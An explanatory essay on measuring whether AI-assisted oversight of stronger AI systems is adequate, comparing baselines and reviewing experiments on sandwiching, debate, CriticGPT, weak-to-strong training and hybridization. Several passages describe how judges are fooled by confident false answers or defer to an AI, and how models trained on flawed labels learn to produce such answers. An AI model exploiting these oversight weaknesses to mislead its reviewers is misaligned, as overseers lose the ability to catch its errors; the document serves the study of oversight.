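# Relative and absolute baselines for judging whether AI-assisted oversight is adequate

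## What has to be measured before oversight can be called good enough?

People who build and use AI systems have to judge what those systems produce. A programmer decides whether to accept code that a model wrote. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to shape chatbot behavior, paid raters decide which of two chatbot answers is better. Developers then train the chatbot on many thousands of these choices, which rewards errors that the raters miss.

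Oversight works only while the judges can tell good work from bad, and that is getting harder. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) gives the example of a model writing millions of lines of new code, which even expert programmers would find very hard to understand. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) notes that models already write vast amounts of code. Much smaller pieces of work can also be hard to check. For *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) chose the task of checking single factual sentences from a chatbot, partly because human raters already struggle with it.

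A common proposal is to have AI help the judges. An assistant might search for evidence, list the flaws in an answer, or argue against another AI while the judge listens. Researchers call this scalable oversight. Jain and colleagues prefer "amplified oversight", because "scalable" can also mean covering a large number of outputs. Here, "oversight method" means any procedure that a person or a weaker model uses to judge or train a stronger AI system.

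An AI assistant that helps a judge review a system may be wrong, and if it is a copy of that system, it may be wrong in the same places. The judge may also trust it too much. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes a dependency trap in which people most want AI where expert human judgment is scarce or unreliable, yet need human judgment in those same areas to know whether the AI is reliable. Someone therefore has to test the assistance, and someone has to decide whether the score is good enough. Researchers use three yardsticks for that decision, and an oversight method can pass by one and fail by another. So far, the decision has mostly concerned experiments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such a method in production.

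### Scoring a judge and scoring a student

Every test of oversight needs ground truth, meaning the answers that the experimenters treat as correct when they score a method. But oversight is meant to handle questions for which nobody has an answer key. Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) proposed a way around this called sandwiching. The experimenters pick a task at which experts succeed but both unaided non-experts and the AI fail. For example, people with no medical training try to get good medical advice out of a model without consulting a doctor or a textbook. Doctors take part only at the end, when they grade the advice. The non-experts are in roughly the position that everyone will be in with a more capable AI, except that the doctors can catch their mistakes.

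Experimenters often replace the experts with an existing answer key. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) took this shortcut in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* when they turned the proposal into an experimental design. Programming problems with test cases also work, because a computer can check the solutions.

With ground truth in hand, researchers run two quite different kinds of experiment.

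In a verdict experiment, a judge answers a set of questions alone, then answers questions from the same set with AI help, and the experimenters count the correct verdicts each time. The judge can be a person or a small language model standing in for one, which is cheaper. Forms of help include debate and consultancy. In debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge. In consultancy, one AI argues for a single answer, which the experimenters often assign at random.

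When a judge marks an AI's answers as correct or incorrect, the share of right verdicts can mislead. If the AI is right on 80 questions out of 100, a judge who approves everything scores 80% without checking anything. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) therefore uses a measure called macro-F1. For the verdict "correct", this measure combines the share of those verdicts that were right with the share of truly correct answers that the judge found. It does the same for "incorrect" and averages the two results. The judge who approves everything scores 0.89 for "correct", zero for "incorrect", and 0.44 overall. Plain accuracy is still common, though, and is enough for comparing the baselines.

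A training experiment scores a student. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, gave it its usual form, which has three training runs:

1. A small model learns the task from ground truth and then labels a fresh set of questions, making a fair number of mistakes. It is the weak supervisor.
2. A much larger model learns the task from those flawed labels. It is the strong student.
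3. The larger model, starting afresh, learns the task from ground truth. Its performance is the strong ceiling.

In weak-to-strong generalization, the weak supervisor gets no help. Researchers hope the student will end up better than its supervisor, because a large model has already learned much of what the task requires and the labels only have to show it roughly what to do. Ansh's *Scalable oversight and weak to strong generalization* contrasts this approach, which tries to make the student learn the right lesson from a supervisor who stays weak, with work that strengthens the supervisor.

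A verdict experiment measures whether a judge's decisions can be believed, while a training experiment measures how a model turns out after learning from a poor judge. The two scores are easy to confuse because both concern a weaker party supervising a stronger one, but neither determines the other. Imagine two judges who are each right 80% of the time and so would get the same score in a verdict experiment. The first makes scattered mistakes, so in any group of similar questions the student model sees about four good labels for every bad one and can learn the pattern behind the good ones. The second is always fooled by the same thing, such as a long, confident answer with one false step. On questions of that kind, the student sees only bad labels and may well learn to write long, confident, false answers.

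In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) treat a judge's accuracy as only a proxy for how useful the judge would be in training. But usefulness in training doesn't show that a judge is accurate enough to rely on now. A programmer who must decide today whether to accept a piece of code gets little help from knowing that a model trained on their judgments could eventually avoid their mistakes.

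The two approaches can also be chained. *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* lists several ways to do this, including one in which people judge debates between AIs and a strong model then learns to extend those judgments to new debates. Each step has its own accuracy, and high accuracy at one step does not guarantee high accuracy at the next.

### Four quantities and three formulas

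The unassisted baseline is the accuracy of the judges on a task without AI help, and assisted accuracy is the accuracy of the same judges on the same task with it. Comparing different people or easier questions would mix the effect of the help with the effect of the change.

The AI-alone baseline is the AI's accuracy without a human judge. It needs to be measured because a judge may defer to the AI, accepting its answer without an independent check. If an AI is right 88% of the time, a judge who defers on every question is also right 88% of the time, and may look like a careful overseer. Recchia and colleagues therefore say that experimenters should test, among other things, whether judges outperform simple deference.

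The last thing to measure is the ceiling, the best performance that anyone has good reason to expect. In a training experiment, it is the strong ceiling from the third run. In a verdict experiment, it is usually the accuracy of experts, or of a judge who has all the relevant information. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested judges on questions about a story that the judges could not read. Their worst case was a "naive judge" who saw only the question and the possible answers, and their best case was an "expert judge" who had the full text. An expert's score reflects what a person knows, while the strong ceiling reflects what one particular model can do after learning from correct labels. Neither is a hard limit, since both experts and models make mistakes.

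The simplest yardstick is the gain over unassisted, in percentage points:

Gain over unassisted = assisted accuracy − unassisted baseline

The next is the performance gap recovered (PGR), which comes from training experiments:

PGR = (strong student − weak supervisor) ÷ (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

A PGR of 0 means that the student does no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that it does as well as if it had learned from ground truth. The figure is negative if the student does worse than its supervisor. The same division works for a judge with help, where the unassisted baseline takes the place of the weak supervisor, assisted accuracy takes the place of the student, and the ceiling is an expert's:

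Fraction of the gap recovered by a judge = (assisted accuracy − unassisted baseline) ÷ (ceiling − unassisted baseline)

This has the same form as PGR and most of the same properties, but it doesn't quite fit Burns and colleagues' definition because no student model has been trained.

The third yardstick is a fixed accuracy target, a level that the experimenters or a regulator set without reference to any comparison group:

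The method passes if assisted accuracy ≥ target

None of these formulas includes the AI-alone baseline, so an experimenter can compute all three without learning whether the judges added anything to the AI's own answers.

### One example in full

Suppose a team tests an AI assistant on two tasks. Unaided people do badly on Task 1 but already do well on Task 2.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
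| Unassisted baseline | 50% | 90% |
| AI-alone baseline | 88% | 91% |
| Assisted accuracy | 80% | 92% |
| Ceiling (experts) | 95% | 93% |
| Gain over unassisted | 30 points | 2 points |
| Fraction of the gap recovered | 30 ÷ 45 = 0.67 | 2 ÷ 3 = 0.67 |
| Fixed target of 90% | fails | passes |

The fraction recovered is the same on both tasks, because the assistant took people two thirds of the way from their starting accuracy to an expert's. The gain is much larger on Task 1, where the assistant added 30 right answers per hundred, than on Task 2, where it added 2, barely enough to justify using it. A fixed target of 90% reverses the order, since Task 2 exceeds it and Task 1 falls ten points short.

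The pass on Task 2 doesn't show that the assistant helped, though, because unaided people were already at 90% and would have met the target without it. Whether a task passes also depends on the choice of target. At 80% both tasks pass, but at 94% no method could be expected to pass on Task 2, because experts reach only 93%.

On Task 1, the AI-alone baseline was 88% accuracy, while people who had the AI's help were right 80% of the time. These judges must therefore have rejected at least 8 correct AI answers per hundred questions. If they had deferred to the AI every time, they would have recovered 38 of the 45 points, or 84% of the gap, and done better on every measure in the table, though still short of 90%. So a method can improve people's accuracy by 30 points and still leave them less accurate than if they had accepted every AI answer.

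On Task 2 the helped judges reached 92%, above both the unaided people and the AI. Researchers call it complementarity when a human and an AI together are more accurate than either alone. According to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), complementarity depends on people and AI making different mistakes, and on having some way to exploit the difference. Here the human judges added only one percentage point to the AI's accuracy, which the fraction recovered does not show.

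### What "adequate" could mean

The yardsticks disagree because they go with different meanings of the word.

Adequate oversight can mean that people supervise better with the AI assistant than without it. This is a sensible standard for someone whose staff will do the checking anyway and who only has to decide whether to give them the assistant. It is also the easiest standard to test, and one reader of Cotra's post suggested it as a fallback when full sandwiching isn't feasible. Task 1 meets it easily, while Task 2 meets it by a margin too narrow to distinguish from chance in a small experiment.

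"Good enough" can also mean close to the best attainable. A researcher choosing which method to develop further needs to know how far each one falls short of that. *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* describes the aim in training as drawing out a strong model's abilities as if developers could train it on ground truth. By this standard, oversight does equally well on the two tasks, even though 20% of the verdicts are wrong on one and 8% on the other.

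"Good enough" can also mean safe enough to rely on, which depends on the remaining errors. If the team's judges give 1,000 verdicts a day on each task, they get 200 wrong on Task 1 and 80 wrong on Task 2. Whether 80 is tolerable depends on what happens after a wrong verdict, which accuracy doesn't measure. Bowman and colleagues propose that if a method falls short in a full program of sandwiching experiments, the program should end with a judgment of how often the method fails and how harmful the failures are likely to be. The direction of the error also matters. Elasky and colleagues point out that when a judge's verdicts serve as a training signal, approving a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. Two judges with 92% accuracy could therefore differ considerably in how safe they are to rely on, if one mostly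 approves wrong answers and the other mostly rejects right ones.

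## What does an improvement over unassisted people show?

When Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching in 2021, the aim was to help a less capable group of people reproduce the judgments of a more capable group, which is more ambitious than beating unassisted people. In one example, researchers first train a coding model on demonstrations and feedback from expert software engineers, then look for a process that people who can't code could use to produce an equally good model. In another, people who know one language and have only a dictionary for the other try to teach a translation model as well as bilingual people could. By this standard, a large improvement that stops well short of the experts is at best a partial success.

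Finding people with the right gap in their knowledge takes effort. A commenter on Cotra's post suggested the easy alternative of taking people who could do the task and giving them too little time or withholding relevant facts. Bowman and colleagues later limited the time, and Khan and colleagues withheld the text. An experimenter who sets such a limit also determines how badly unaided people do, and therefore how much the AI can help.

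### The 2022 experiment

Bowman and colleagues were the first to try Cotra's proposal, in simplified form, with two sets of multiple-choice questions. One, MMLU, has exam questions, largely from practice tests at high-school, university and professional level. The other, QuALITY, has questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, which ordinarily take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants had five minutes for each QuALITY question and were instructed not to read the story from start to finish.

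The data-labeling company Surge AI recruited ten people, five for each task, and paid them at least $20 an hour with no bonus for correct answers. They answered 100 questions with the help of a chat assistant, then a different 100 without the assistant, web search, or any other outside help. The assistant was a language model with 52 billion parameters, far weaker than the models of 2026, so the accuracies below, from this one early experiment, don't show what people with AI help achieve today.

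Participants could question the assistant however they liked. On MMLU, they soon came to trust its facts but not its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Some asked about each answer option in a separate true-or-false question and cleared the conversation between questions, because the assistant tended to stay consistent with its earlier mistakes. On QuALITY, they asked for quotations that contained the answer and then searched the story to check them.

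| | MMLU | QuALITY (five minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted person | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Unassisted people, votes pooled | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| AI alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| AI alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Assisted person | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Assisted people, votes pooled | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The single-person rows are averages over four participants. The pooled rows combine the same four people's answers to each question, with more weight given to confident answers.

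With AI assistance, individuals scored 18.2 points higher on MMLU and 28.2 points higher on QuALITY than without it. The paper's headline gain of up to 36 points comes from pooled votes on QuALITY, where accuracy rose from 50.0% without assistance to 86.0% with it. Assisted individuals also beat the AI's best score by about 10 points on both tasks, which people in several later studies failed to do.

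On MMLU, four unassisted people who voted together reached 66.0%, 8.8 points above the average individual. Asking three more people therefore provided almost half the improvement that the assistant did. On QuALITY, pooling unassisted people's answers added only 1.4 points, presumably because none of them had read enough of the story.

Bowman and colleagues concluded that the two tasks suit sandwiching experiments and that a language model can help people with questions that neither the person nor the model can answer reliably alone. But they called chatting with an assistant a trivial baseline strategy, and wrote that their results don't justify relying on it to oversee more capable systems or in high-stakes situations. One reason was that participants sometimes accepted false claims that sounded plausible. On MMLU, the assistant raised people's average confidence by 26 points but their accuracy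 by only 18. Even when the pooled vote reached the highest possible confidence, it was wrong 19% of the time on MMLU and 12% of the time on QuALITY.

### The distance left to the experts

Subtracting assisted accuracy from the expert estimates gives the errors that remained after the help.

| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Gain, one person | 18.2 points | 28.2 points |
| Left to the experts, one person | 14.6 points | 16.7 points |
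| Gain, votes pooled | 12.0 points | 36.0 points |
| Left to the experts, votes pooled | 12.0 points | 7.5 points |

The assistant helped individuals more on QuALITY than on MMLU, but assisted individuals were also further from the experts on QuALITY. They got about 23% of QuALITY questions wrong, while the experts got between 6% and 7% wrong. On MMLU, assisted individuals got about 25% wrong and the experts about 10%. A reader couldn't work out these gaps from the gains alone.

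The expert figures are rough. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), which introduced MMLU, estimated expert accuracy at 89.8% from the scores of exam takers at the 95th percentile, with an educated guess wherever those scores were missing. The QuALITY figure comes from people who count as experts mainly because they had no time limit. They needed no special expertise, since the questions are meant for any college-educated adult who is fluent in English and has read the story.

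### Counting flaws instead of verdicts

A multiple-choice score gives full credit for a right answer reached for the wrong reason. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) point out in *FindTheFlaws* that most oversight studies, including Bowman's, score yes-or-no verdicts or their equivalent. Far fewer check whether a judge who rejects a flawed solution has found the flaw. A judge who rejects buggy code because of a harmless line scores as well as one who found the bug, but will probably do worse on the next program.

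Two OpenAI experiments measured something closer to a reviewer's work of finding and describing flaws. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model to criticize summaries. They asked paid labelers to write as many criticisms of a summary as they could, either alone or while seeing up to eight of the model's criticisms, which they could adopt with a click and then edit. With the model's help, labelers wrote about 50% more criticisms.

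A longer list of criticisms may only contain more bad ones, so Saunders and colleagues also had people write misleading summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-detect flaw. Unassisted labelers found the planted flaw 27% of the time, compared with 45% for assisted labelers. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) fairly described the overall result as people finding flaws "much more often", but assisted labelers still missed more than half of the planted flaws.

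The writers of the misleading summaries then judged which of the labelers' criticisms were valid. The valid share was similar without help (73%) and with it (71%). But because assisted labelers wrote more criticisms, the average number of valid ones per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96. The same figures imply that invalid criticisms rose by a similar proportion, from roughly 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

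False alarms were a bigger problem with code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that comments on errors in code. Their reviewers were contractors from the pool OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. They had a median of five years' experience in Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on a review. Assisted reviewers started with a form that contained CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, delete, edit or add to.

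Contractors with CriticGPT wrote substantially more comprehensive reviews than contractors alone, meaning their reviews left out fewer serious problems. Their reviews also contained more nitpicks and more "hallucinated" bugs, which are errors that the code doesn't have. CriticGPT alone produced even more of these, so the contractors filtered out some of its false alarms, but their reviews were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. The combination did well at finding problems compared with unassisted contractors, but CriticGPT achieved all of that gain without a human reviewer.

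Counting only the flaws found would favor an assistant that flags every line, since it would never miss a bug. McAleese and colleagues saw a mild form of this problem, as critics that invented more bugs also tended to catch more real ones. They tuned the length of CriticGPT's reviews to balance the two, but did not know which balance would be best for training a model. A rater who acts on a false alarm gives good code a low score, so any reported gain in flaws found should include the false-alarm rate.

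OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reported to the public that people with CriticGPT's help outperformed people without it 60% of the time. This win rate compares two reviews of the same code, and 50% would mean no difference. It doesn't measure how good either review was. Assisted reviewers could win 60% of comparisons whether both groups find nearly every bug or miss most of them.

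### How the unassisted baseline ends up low

The gain is a difference, so anything that lowers the unassisted score raises it, even if the assistant stays exactly the same.

The time limit on QuALITY is the clearest case. *QuALITY* (2021) sought questions that people could not answer in a hurry. It tested each question on five workers who had only brief access to the story, and paid question writers bonuses based on how difficult their questions were for people. Hurried readers were therefore bound to do badly on these questions. Bowman's participants had more time than those workers, but still too little to read the story.

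Unassisted readers scored 48.6% with five minutes, and groups of readers scored 93.5% with as long as they wanted. Participants with the assistant scored 76.8% in five minutes. A person reading alone could presumably match that score with more time, perhaps 15 or 20 minutes. Compared with that reader, assisted participants would be no more accurate, only 10 or 15 minutes faster. Saving time may be useful, but it is different from helping people judge something they could not have judged with any amount of time, which is the problem that oversight of very capable AI is supposed to solve.

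Experimenters sometimes choose a difficult setting for this reason. Saunders and colleagues picked longer passages to see a larger effect, and told labelers to read only as much as they needed. Both choices are reasonable in an early test of whether criticisms can help at all, because a small experiment can't detect a small effect. But the 50% increase therefore applies to long texts that people had not necessarily read in full, and the increase on short texts could be much smaller.

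Who is recruited matters at least as much. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* reports that unspecialized workers from the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk scored 34.5% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. Bowman's four participants averaged 57.2%. An assisted accuracy of 75.4% is 41 points above the Mechanical Turk workers and 18 above Bowman's participants, but 14 points below the estimate for experts. The comparison is artificial, since Mechanical Turk workers might have used the same assistant less well. Still, the 23-point difference between the two unassisted groups is larger than the whole gain that Bowman's paper reports for individuals on MMLU.

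Selection can also happen after recruitment. Bowman and colleagues hired five people per task and reported results for four. They left out one person who had scored 84% on MMLU without help and another who had scored 89% on QuALITY, both well above the AI, because sandwiching requires people who lack something that the AI can supply. The researchers could not entirely rule out cheating but thought these two were simply very good at trivia and speed-reading.

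That reason is sound within the design, but excluding these people affects the result. With all five people included, the unassisted baselines would have been 62.6% and 56.7%. If the assistant had made no difference to the two strong participants, the average gains would have fallen from 18.2 to 14.6 points on MMLU and from 28.2 to 22.6 on QuALITY. If it had misled them, the gains would have been smaller still. The authors acknowledge that removing such people makes it harder to notice when the assistant doesn't help. A real team of reviewers is likely to include a few people like them.

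Low effort weakens the unassisted baseline just as low ability does. McAleese and colleagues gave three reasons why contractors caught so many fewer bugs than the AI, in order of importance: contractors working alone made fewer comments, they sometimes lacked the necessary knowledge (of a particular Python library, for example), and some of the bugs were hard to find. A manager might fix the first problem without any AI, perhaps by paying for each confirmed bug or asking for a minimum number of comments. To the extent that such measures would work, part of CriticGPT's gain comes from making up for short reviews.

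In the same paper, CriticGPT also examined ChatGPT training examples that one rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer again with its criticism, and in 24% of cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without criticisms, a second rater substantially lowered the rating of only 6% of answers that the first had called flawless. The two groups were probably not reviewing comparable answers, because CriticGPT had already picked out suspicious ones for the assisted group. The 18-point difference may therefore partly reflect CriticGPT's choice of which answers to check. That is a real benefit, but it is separate from helping reviewers judge a given answer better.

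Practice can inflate a gain as well. Suppose new raters start at 60% and would reach 68% after a hundred questions with or without help. A team that tests them first alone and then with an assistant that adds 4 points will see scores rise from about 60% to 72%, and may report a 12-point gain when 8 points came from practice. Bowman and colleagues avoided this by running the assisted round first, so that any learning would raise the unassisted score and shrink the gain. They also found little sign of learning, with accuracy in the assisted round improving by an average of only 0.7 points between the first half and the second. But people had already answered 100 questions by the time they worked alone, and if they were tired or bored, the unassisted baseline would be too low. Letting a random half of the participants start without help would deal with both problems.

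### Information and judgment

An assistant can raise accuracy by giving people facts they lack or by helping them weigh the facts they already have. The improvement over unassisted people is the sum of both effects.

Much of the QuALITY gain probably came from access to information. The assistant had the whole story, while the participants had five minutes, and one participant found it most reliable to request a quotation and check it. A good search tool would have provided some of the same help. On MMLU, people without the assistant could not use a search engine, so the experiment compared having an AI assistant with having no help. Most people with an exam question and a computer would look things up.

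One way to separate the two effects is to add a third group that gets the information without the AI's explanations or arguments. Suppose unassisted people score 50%, people with a search tool score 70%, and people with an AI assistant score 78%. People with the assistant score 28 points higher than unassisted people, but the search tool alone provides 20 of those points, so only 8 are specific to the assistant. Experiments on debate often compare it with consultancy for a related reason, since the judge receives information from an AI in both.

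Information still counts as help, but the result is hard to apply to more capable systems. Bowman's QuALITY participants could check a quotation by searching the story for it. On MMLU they could check the assistant's facts only against its other answers and what they already knew. If a future AI reports the result of an experiment that no human has run, the reviewer will be in the MMLU participants' position or a worse one. A gain that came from quotations people could check is weak evidence of how well they would judge such a report.

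The experiment on summaries comes closer to testing judgment. Labelers had the full text and no time limit, and could have found the planted flaws by reading carefully. With the assistant, the share of flaws they found rose from 27% to 45%, because it pointed to problems they could then verify. But labelers were allowed not to read everything, so some of the help must have replaced reading.

### When unaided review is the real alternative

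Measuring the gain over unassisted people best suits a situation like OpenAI's, where contractors were going to rate ChatGPT's code with or without CriticGPT. McAleese and colleagues concede that some people could surely outperform the models, but they compared CriticGPT with their own contractors because those were the people who did the work. Elite programmers would have been a more impressive but less relevant baseline. On the day it published the results, OpenAI said that it was beginning to integrate similar models into its rating process, and improvement over its existing raters was the right thing to measure for that decision.

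The comparison also isolates the effect of the help, as long as the experimenter has controlled for order and fatigue. It doesn't depend on knowing how well experts would do. The 90% figure for experts on MMLU could be off by several points, and the measured gain would still be 18.2 points.

A fair comparison gives the unassisted group whatever its members would use if the AI assistant didn't exist. Another reader of Cotra's post used similar reasoning to argue that an AI giving health advice should have to beat an average family doctor, because that is whom most people would otherwise ask. Beating a layperson would be too low a standard, and beating the best specialist too high. For MMLU, the unassisted group should have a search engine, and for QuALITY, half an hour with the story. For code review, it might have a second contractor, if one costs about as much as the assistant.

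Sometimes unaided people can't review an AI system's work in any reasonable time, so the alternative to assisted review is no review at all. A company might then let the system act only if assisted people can check what it does. Improvement over unaided reviewers has little bearing on that decision, because the company would never have relied on them. It needs to know how many errors the assisted reviewers still miss.

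## Should assisted people also have to beat the AI alone?

Assisted people can outscore unassisted people just by deferring to the AI. Someone who would score 60% alone but copies an AI that is right 90% of the time gains 30 points without catching any of the AI's errors. That is more than individuals gained on either task in Bowman's 2022 experiment.

One remedy is to require assisted people to beat the AI-alone baseline as well, because someone who only copies the AI's answers can at best match it.

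### How copying can pass for checking

A single accuracy figure combines results on questions the AI got right with results on questions it got wrong. Suppose four reviewers judge the same 100 questions, and the AI is right on 90 of them.

| Reviewer | Right where the AI is right (of 90) | Right where the AI is wrong (of 10) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 54 | 6 | 60% |
| Has AI help and mostly trusts it | 85 | 2 | 87% |
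| Copies the AI | 90 | 0 | 90% |
| Has AI help and checks it | 86 | 6 | 92% |

The trusting reviewer is 27 points more accurate than the one who works alone, but catches only two of the AI's errors instead of six. The loss barely affects the total because the AI makes so few errors:

Reviewer's accuracy = (AI accuracy × share right where the AI is right) + (AI error rate × share right where the AI is wrong)

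If an AI is right 90% of the time, a one-point gain in people's accuracy on the cases it gets right raises their overall accuracy nine times as much as a one-point gain on the cases it gets wrong. The easiest way for an assistant to raise people's accuracy is therefore to make them agree with it more often.

Only the last reviewer beats the AI, by correcting six wrong answers and spoiling four right ones. To beat the AI, anyone with the final say has to correct more answers than they spoil, which gets harder as the AI improves. If the same reviewer, with the same skill, checked an AI that was right 99% of the time, they would correct 0.6 answers per hundred and spoil about 4.4. Their accuracy would rise to about 95%, but they would fail the test because that is about four points below the AI's accuracy.

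### How often assisted people beat the AI

In most experiments, assisted people don't beat the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI alone, and the two together. It distinguishes "human augmentation", where the combination does better than the person alone, from "human-AI synergy", where the combination does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. Synergy is the paper's term for complementarity.

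Hedges' g allows comparison between tasks with different scoring. It is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. On this measure, combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.64, a medium to large effect, but did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23, a small effect.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, the combination beat both, by 0.46, but when the AI did better, the combination did worse than the AI, by 0.54. One team had run the same experiment on several tasks, using an AI that was 73% accurate on each. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI's help, which was still below the AI's 73%. They classified photos of birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who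 are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. That is discouraging for oversight, which people need most where the AI is better than they are.

These experiments ended in mid-2023 and mostly used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, an update on generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) found the same pattern in 420 papers. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35. AI agents did the searching and data extraction, with only small checks by the researchers, so individual entries may be wrong. The second figure is based on 171 of the 1,955 results, because the other experiments did not report how the AI did alone. For more than nine in ten of the results, we therefore can't tell whether people added anything to the AI's answers.

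Most of this research isn't about overseeing AI, but two experiments by Recchia and colleagues are. Their questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban (an artificial language), and few participants could answer them from memory.

In the first experiment, 192 people from the recruitment site Prolific each answered four two-choice questions, first alone and then after questioning GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model. The model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. People were right 55% of the time alone and 71% of the time after the conversation, a gain of 16 points but still significantly below the model's 75%. The half who had also read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation scored 73%, which was not significantly different from 75%, and the other half scored 69%.

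The second experiment gave people much more opportunity to check. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. GPT-4 also gave half of them a list of things to look up to test its answer. People with the list scored 73% and people without it scored 74%, whereas someone who accepted every answer without checking would have scored 75%.

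The research made participants more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. Many treated a lack of contrary evidence as support for the answer. One participant wrote about a legal question, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided." The list was part of the problem, since experts judged that only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer.

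Ten more people did the same research without any AI and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers. The group was small and was not randomly assigned, but its scores suggest that on these questions GPT-4's answer added little to 20 minutes of searching. If so, even the gain over unassisted people would disappear against a fair baseline of people who could also search. Recchia and colleagues caution that they tried only simple forms of help and that their results are little evidence of how well better forms might work.

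### Dividing the work by confidence

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind beat the AI alone by having people judge only some of the material. The task was to judge whether each of 1,918 sentences from Gemini, Google's chatbot, was factually accurate. An AI rater with a search engine judged every sentence 50 times, and the researchers used the share of matching verdicts as its confidence. The AI rater was right on 87.7% of the sentences, while individual people were right 75.1% of the time and a majority vote among them 80.6%.

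The researchers then kept the AI's verdict wherever its confidence was above 62% and used the human vote on the remaining 280 sentences. On those, people were right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI. This method, called hybridization, brought overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Next, they tried nine forms of AI assistance on the low-confidence sentences. Only one improved people's accuracy significantly, from 69.3% to 73.3%. This version showed the AI's search results and the quotations the AI had selected as evidence, but not its reasoning or verdict. Where the AI's verdict was right, people scored 79.3% with this evidence and 71.3% without help. Where it was wrong, they scored 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without help, a difference that could be due to chance. When the display also included the AI's reasoning and verdict, people reached 86% where the AI was right but did significantly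 worse than unassisted people where it was wrong, and the two effects roughly canceled out.

Hybridization with the evidence display reached 91.3%, the best result in the study. That figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure its benefit. Practice may also have raised it, since people from earlier rounds could take part again.

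Practice mattered in a later round, when people from the same pool scored 82.7% without help, up from 75.1% in the first round. The evidence display no longer improved their accuracy on the low-confidence sentences, and a display with the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence now reduced it. An assistant that helps new raters may therefore be useless or harmful a few months later, and a company that relies on the original test would not notice.

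Hybridization also limits which errors people can catch, because they don't review sentences where the AI's confidence is high. Jain and colleagues' accuracy figures imply that the AI made about 236 errors, about 125 of them on such sentences. The combined system is more accurate than the AI alone, but more than half of the AI's errors would never have reached a person.

Hybridization also needs an AI that is less confident when it is wrong. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried hybridization on a mixture of exam questions, factual questions, long stories and transcripts that might contain deception. Accuracy rose from 68.9% for the AI alone to only 69.3%. People were right where the AI was wrong on just 8.9% of the questions, and the AI was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, so its confidence could not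 be used to identify those questions.

### Beating the AI without catching its errors

Beating the AI doesn't necessarily mean that people found its mistakes. Copying all its answers only ties with it, but people can win by answering the questions they already know and copying the AI on the rest. Recchia and colleagues noticed this when they reanalyzed the transcripts of Bowman's experiment.

Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 four-choice questions and guesses on the other 60, scoring about 55%. An AI is right 65% of the time, both on the questions the person knows and on the rest. If the person answers the 40 and copies the AI on the 60, they score 40 + 39 = 79%. This beats both the person's 55% and the AI's 65%, even though the person never evaluated anything the AI wrote. The advantage over the AI alone shrinks as the AI gets more of the person's 40 questions right.

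The transcripts fit this explanation for the exam questions. People sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and they did best on questions where they sent none. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, so this evidence is only suggestive. Recchia and colleagues found no such pattern for the questions about stories, where people had little prior knowledge.

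Xu and colleagues report another win of doubtful value. On the questions where the AI was least confident, they showed people its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%, a lead of about one question. They improved by 17.4 points on questions the AI got right, but by only 5.3 points on those it got wrong, which was not statistically significant.

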